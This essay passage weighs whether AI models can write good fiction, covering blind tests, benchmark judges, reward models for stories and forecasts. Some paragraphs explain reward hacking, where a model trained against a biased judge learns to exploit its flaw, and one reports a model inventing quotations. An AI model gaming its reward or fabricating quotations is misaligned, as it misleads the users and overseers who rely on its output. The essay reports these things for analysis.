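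He also argues that language requires an intention to communicate, which a model doesn't have (Longreads quotes this part of the essay). If he is right, no AI novel will ever be communication, however much people enjoy it. That would permanently limit what an AI novel can be, but not how good its sentences or plot can get. Blind tests can't settle whether he is right, because the readers judge only the text.

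### A life to draw on

In *Fable is very good* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan describes how easily Anthropic's Fable model adapted to the deliberately odd way he organizes his code. But he says it can't match his prose, and he thinks his style is beyond such models because "it's just too much to simulate, a whole human mind and body". He adds that even a very strange piece of code contains far fewer choices than a paragraph of prose.

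The best evidence against Sloan comes from the author fine-tuning experiment. Readers with creative writing training usually found the fine-tuned models' excerpts closer to an author's style than imitations by other writers. A model can therefore learn much of an author's style from their books alone, at least well enough to imitate it for a page and a half.

This doesn't show that a model could write the author's next book. A novelist may use something that happened last year, or a childhood memory they have never written down, and training on the earlier books wouldn't supply either.

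Another reply is that novelists often write about lives they haven't lived, and that a model learns from the accounts of millions of people. That is reasonable, but it isn't based on an experiment. Researchers could run one by interviewing a person at length about events the person has never written about, then giving the interviews to a model. The model, the person and a novelist could each write a story about those events, and readers could compare the three.

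### Does prediction favour the expected?

In principle, a program that predicts text perfectly doesn't have to write predictable stories. Suppose one writer in a hundred would follow a wedding scene with a murder. A model that had learned this exactly would write the murder about one time in a hundred at a temperature of 1. Much of the loss of variety in real models comes from post-training, which companies can change.

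Language models seem to be more certain about what comes next than good writers are, according to *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026). The researchers also scored the quality of passages with a program trained on experts' preferences. Passages with more uncertainty tended to score higher, but the correlation averaged only 0.109 for the models' writing and was slightly weaker for human writing. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in the scores.

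Good writing needs more than surprise, since random words are very surprising. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) proposes that the best writing is unlikely in general but likely once one takes into account everything the story requires. For a single ending, the idea amounts to

calibrated surprise = log₂(chance given all the clues / chance without them).

The result is in bits, and each bit means the clues have doubled the chance. The table shows invented figures for three possible murderers in a detective novel.

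| Murderer | Chance without the clues | Chance given all the clues | Calibrated surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obvious suspect | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| A stranger nobody has mentioned | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 bits |
| The sister everyone overlooked | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | about 9 bits |

If this is right, a model could use its own probabilities to find good endings, and prediction could help it be original. But the researchers tested the theory on only 20 pairs of texts. The study of uncertainty also provides slight evidence against the theory, since continuations more closely tied to the preceding passage tended to score a little lower. However, that study's measure is based only on the earlier text, while *Calibrated Surprise* also includes the author's intentions and the logic of the real world.

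### What the companies have said about their models' prose

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had an unnamed, unreleased model that was "really good" at creative writing. He posted a 1,172-word story it had written when asked for metafiction about AI and grief. In it, a woman called Mila talks to a chatbot about losing her partner, Kai.

The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* collects reactions to the story. The novelist Jeanette Winterson found it "beautiful and moving", partly because of how it reflects on its own limits. Kyle Barr of Gizmodo called it trash, and "doubly trash" because AI had written it. Both knew AI had written the story, and a single example that a chief executive chose can't show how well the model usually wrote. The prompt also helped, because a chatbot that doesn't understand grief is an unusually suitable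 narrator for a story that reflects on its own limits.

Ten months later, Altman responded to user complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model that OpenAI had promoted partly for its natural style. "I think we just screwed that up," he told developers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it sometimes neglects one thing while focusing on another.

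This is useful evidence because it goes against the company's interest. It shows that prose can get worse while a model's other abilities improve, and suggests that some of the weakness comes from a company's priorities, which can change.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it promised fewer stock phrases, and Every's reviewers agreed that the model used fewer. On their editorial tasks, its drafts had fewer signs of AI writing than any other model's, and it got the highest score they had recorded for filling in a missing passage of an essay. It was weaker at short social media posts, one of which included the lines "That’s not a failure… It’s what automation does."

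The tests covered essays and business writing, so they provide little evidence about fiction, but they are relevant to journalism. When asked for 8 to 12 exact quotations from Every's staff, Fable 5.1 supplied 43, and 5 of the 27 that the reviewers could check weren't in the source material. Anthropic had given Every early access to the model but had no input on the review.

GPT-6 Astra came out in the same month. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model can match a user's writing style in documents. It gives about 40 test results, but none for fiction or prose style. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, also from Every, reports that the model produced writing the reviewers wanted to keep, though it tended to add text the task didn't need.

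Sudowrite's *New AI Model* (2026) is more directly about fiction, since the company sells software to novelists. In Sudowrite's early tests, Astra sounded "a bit more human" than earlier GPT models. The company expected better continuity between chapters but said it still had a lot to learn about how the model handled long fiction. This is fairly modest praise from a company with a reason to promote its newest feature.

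Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the successor to Fable 5.1 as a model for technical work. Its 14 published tests range from protein design to robotics, and none measures prose. The writing may still have improved, but finding out would require outside tests.

### Rising scores, and who awards them

The best-known outside test of creative writing is run by EQ-Bench. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model writes three responses to each of 32 prompts. Another language model then scores them against a list of criteria and compares them in pairs. The results become an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the standard formula gives its expected share of wins as

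1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

LLM Stats lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking as the leader, with an Elo rating of 1,722. EVY's *Best LLMs for writing* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 2,216 by April 2026, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 2,024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,991. If the two lists are comparable, Opus 4.7 should beat Grok 4.1 about 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 75 percent of the time. The lists may not be comparable, because they come from different websites and Elo ratings can shift as new models join.

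A bigger problem is the judge, which Surge AI identifies as a program based on Claude 3.7. EQ-Bench uses the same model to judge its test of emotional intelligence. If the judge gives higher scores to the kind of prose these models tend to write, a rising score may mean that their prose shows more of the habits readers complain about.

Surge compared the program's choices with those of professional screenwriters, poets and other experienced writers. The program's choices matched theirs as little as 43 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. One prompt asked for a story about leaving high school in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model then in second place on EQ-Bench used four metaphors in its first five sentences, including "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". The human judges preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. The program strongly preferred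 the overwritten one, even when judging how well each story avoided clichés.

Surge sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that automatic judges fail. The phrase "as little as" also implies that agreement was sometimes higher. Surge based its own ranking on more than 5,000 blind comparisons by expert writers. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places. GPT-5.2 did well at emails and marketing copy but struggled with more creative tasks, which fits Altman's admission.

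Surge's ranking compares models with one another, so it can't show whether any of them is catching up with human writers. Neither ranking measures variety between stories, so a model could win every comparison with the same story.

Simple counts of bad habits don't depend on a judge's taste. NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* scores models on how well they avoid stock AI words, and its *Sentence opener variety* scores how much their sentence openings vary. Higher is better in both columns.

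| Model | Avoids stock words | Varies sentence openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 3% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.7% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.2 is far better than GPT-4o on the first measure and far worse on the second. Each test has only 18 scenarios, but the same thing seemed to happen when researchers banned the names a model used most, and it began to overuse others. Companies can train away the habits users complain about while other habits grow unnoticed.

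### Why mathematics is easier to reward

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, compared with 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, down from 240. The training that helps so much with mathematics is hard to apply to stories, so fiction may not improve as fast.

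That training is reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can score a million attempts quickly and almost without error. One person working full time would need more than 30 years (about 67,000 hours) to read a million stories of 1,000 words, and more than 3,000 years to read a million novels of 100,000 words.

The readers would also disagree with one another. *UniCreative* (2026) points out that creative writing has no definitive right answer and a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a comparison, so its judge compares two texts at a time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models for creative writing using lists of criteria, collects seven times the usual number of judgements to reduce random variation. If the errors are independent, averaging seven judgements reduces the typical random error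 by a factor of about 2.6. But averaging does not resolve real disagreement over quality, as the researchers acknowledge, or correct a preference that the judge shows every time.

Suppose a judge's score is a story's true quality plus 0.2 for every metaphor. A restrained story of quality 8 with three metaphors scores 8.6. An overwritten story of quality 6 with 15 metaphors scores 9.0, so training favours the worse story. Asking the same judge again gives the same result. Researchers call exploiting a flaw like this reward hacking, and longer training can make it worse because the model gets better at it.

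Some progress should carry over, though. A program can check fairly well whether a character's eyes have changed colour, because that is a factual question. On OpenAI's test of finding particular items among similar ones in very long texts, Astra scored 96.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8 percent at lengths of 512,000 to a million tokens. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can also keep notes on earlier work and search it later, which would be just as useful for a novel. Contradictions in model-written novels may therefore become rare well before the plots become interesting.

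### Training a judge of stories

People can't read enough stories, so researchers train reward models to predict what people would prefer. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built one at the Chinese company Alibaba, which they describe in *Rewarding Creativity*. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories, after professional screenwriters had chosen the better story in each pair. The screenwriters hadn't explained their choices, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair and pick a winner. They kept an analysis only if Gemini picked the same story as the screenwriters regardless of which story it was shown first.

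About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third, compared with the quarter that would have passed with two independent coin tosses. Gemini was therefore not a very good substitute for a screenwriter. The reward model first learned to imitate these analyses. It was then trained on the remaining pairs and on others where several AI models all agreed on the verdict.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the judge must pick the story people prefer from each of 1,133 groups of four. The table shows how often various judges chose correctly in the two studies.

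| Judge | Choosing between two stories (chance: 50%) | Choosing among four (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model trained by Li and colleagues | 54.1% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% | |
| GPT-4o | | 66.3% |
| Li and colleagues' reward model | 68.3% | |
| Xia and colleagues' reward model | | 75.0% |

Specialized training helps, but even the better judges are often wrong. A judge with 68 percent accuracy will pick the worse of two stories about one time in three. Training can average out such mistakes if they are random, but not if they all favour the same kind of story.

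Xia and colleagues found that existing automated judges did much worse when people preferred a human-written story to the AI ones. A model trained to score well with such judges would learn to write less like a person. Half of the eight existing reward models they tested scored below 25 percent on average, no better than choosing at random. One of these, at 24 percent, supplied the quality scores in the study of uncertainty. It was trained on short passages, so it may judge those better than whole stories, but its scores still call for some caution.

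The new judges may also reflect AI taste. Language models chose the preferred story in more than half of the roughly 100,000 pairs that Xia and colleagues used for training. Four language models also ranked most of the test stories before people checked the results. The 75 percent figure therefore partly measures agreement with other models. Li and colleagues have a similar problem because they kept only the pairs on which several models agreed, which favors the taste those models share.

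Li and colleagues then used their judge to train a story-writing model. For each prompt, the model wrote several stories, and one chosen at random served as the reference. The judge gave every other story +1 if it was better than the reference and −1 if it was worse. Human evaluators then compared the trained model with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model's story 59 percent of the time and Gemini's 25 percent of the time, and called the rest ties.

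This is the most encouraging result, because people judged the final stories. But each prompt supplied the background, the characters and an outline, and the examples used in training were at most 2,000 characters, or about a page. So the method improved how a model writes a scene that someone else has planned. Xia and colleagues instead used their judge to pick the best of 16 finished stories. In fewer than 30 percent of cases, it picked a worse story than the rival judge did. Picking from finished stories could improve what a reader sees without changing how the model writes, though all 16 stories may be much alike.

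### Forecasts and what would count against them

Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar made one of the boldest forecasts in March 2025, after reading OpenAI's story about grief. He wrote that publishers would soon use detailed prompts to create thousand-page epics "indistinguishable from those written by George RR Martin". He gave no deadline, but 21 months later, publishers in the best-known cases have been dropping novels over suspected AI use. If Martin's regular readers can still easily tell such a book from a human one in 2030, it would be fair to call his forecast wrong.

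In the same month, Barr forecast that large language models were "losing steam". The results in mathematics have already refuted this as a general claim, but it could still be right about fiction. Blind tests that also include human stories would refute it there if expert readers preferred each new generation of models to the last.

When Altman apologized for GPT-5.2 in January 2026, he said later versions of GPT-5 would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, so this forecast can now be tested. If experienced writers compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and see no clear improvement, the forecast was wrong. Altman also thinks that even models built for coding should write well, and he expects general-purpose models to dominate. A specialized fiction model that stayed clearly ahead of them for several years would be evidence against that expectation.

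Chakrabarty and colleagues expect models to overcome their difficulty handling plot and theme across thousands of words. It would count against that prediction if, several years from now, readers still turned away from AI stories as the stories got longer. Lawrence was certain in 2025 that human authors would beat AI every time with 20,000-word novellas. A single well-run contest that AI won would refute that claim.

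Sloan's July 2026 forecast concerns only his own style, which makes it easier to test. Researchers could fine-tune a model on his novels and ask it for a new chapter. If readers who know his books well couldn't tell the model's chapter from an unpublished one of his own, the forecast would be wrong, though he could still be right that a novel needs a life behind it.

Chiang's position is the hardest to test. If a model wrote an excellent novel from a 100-word prompt, and nobody chose among its drafts, that would show that a model can make the choices the prompt leaves out and make them well. Chiang could still say the book wasn't art, because no one meant anything by it.
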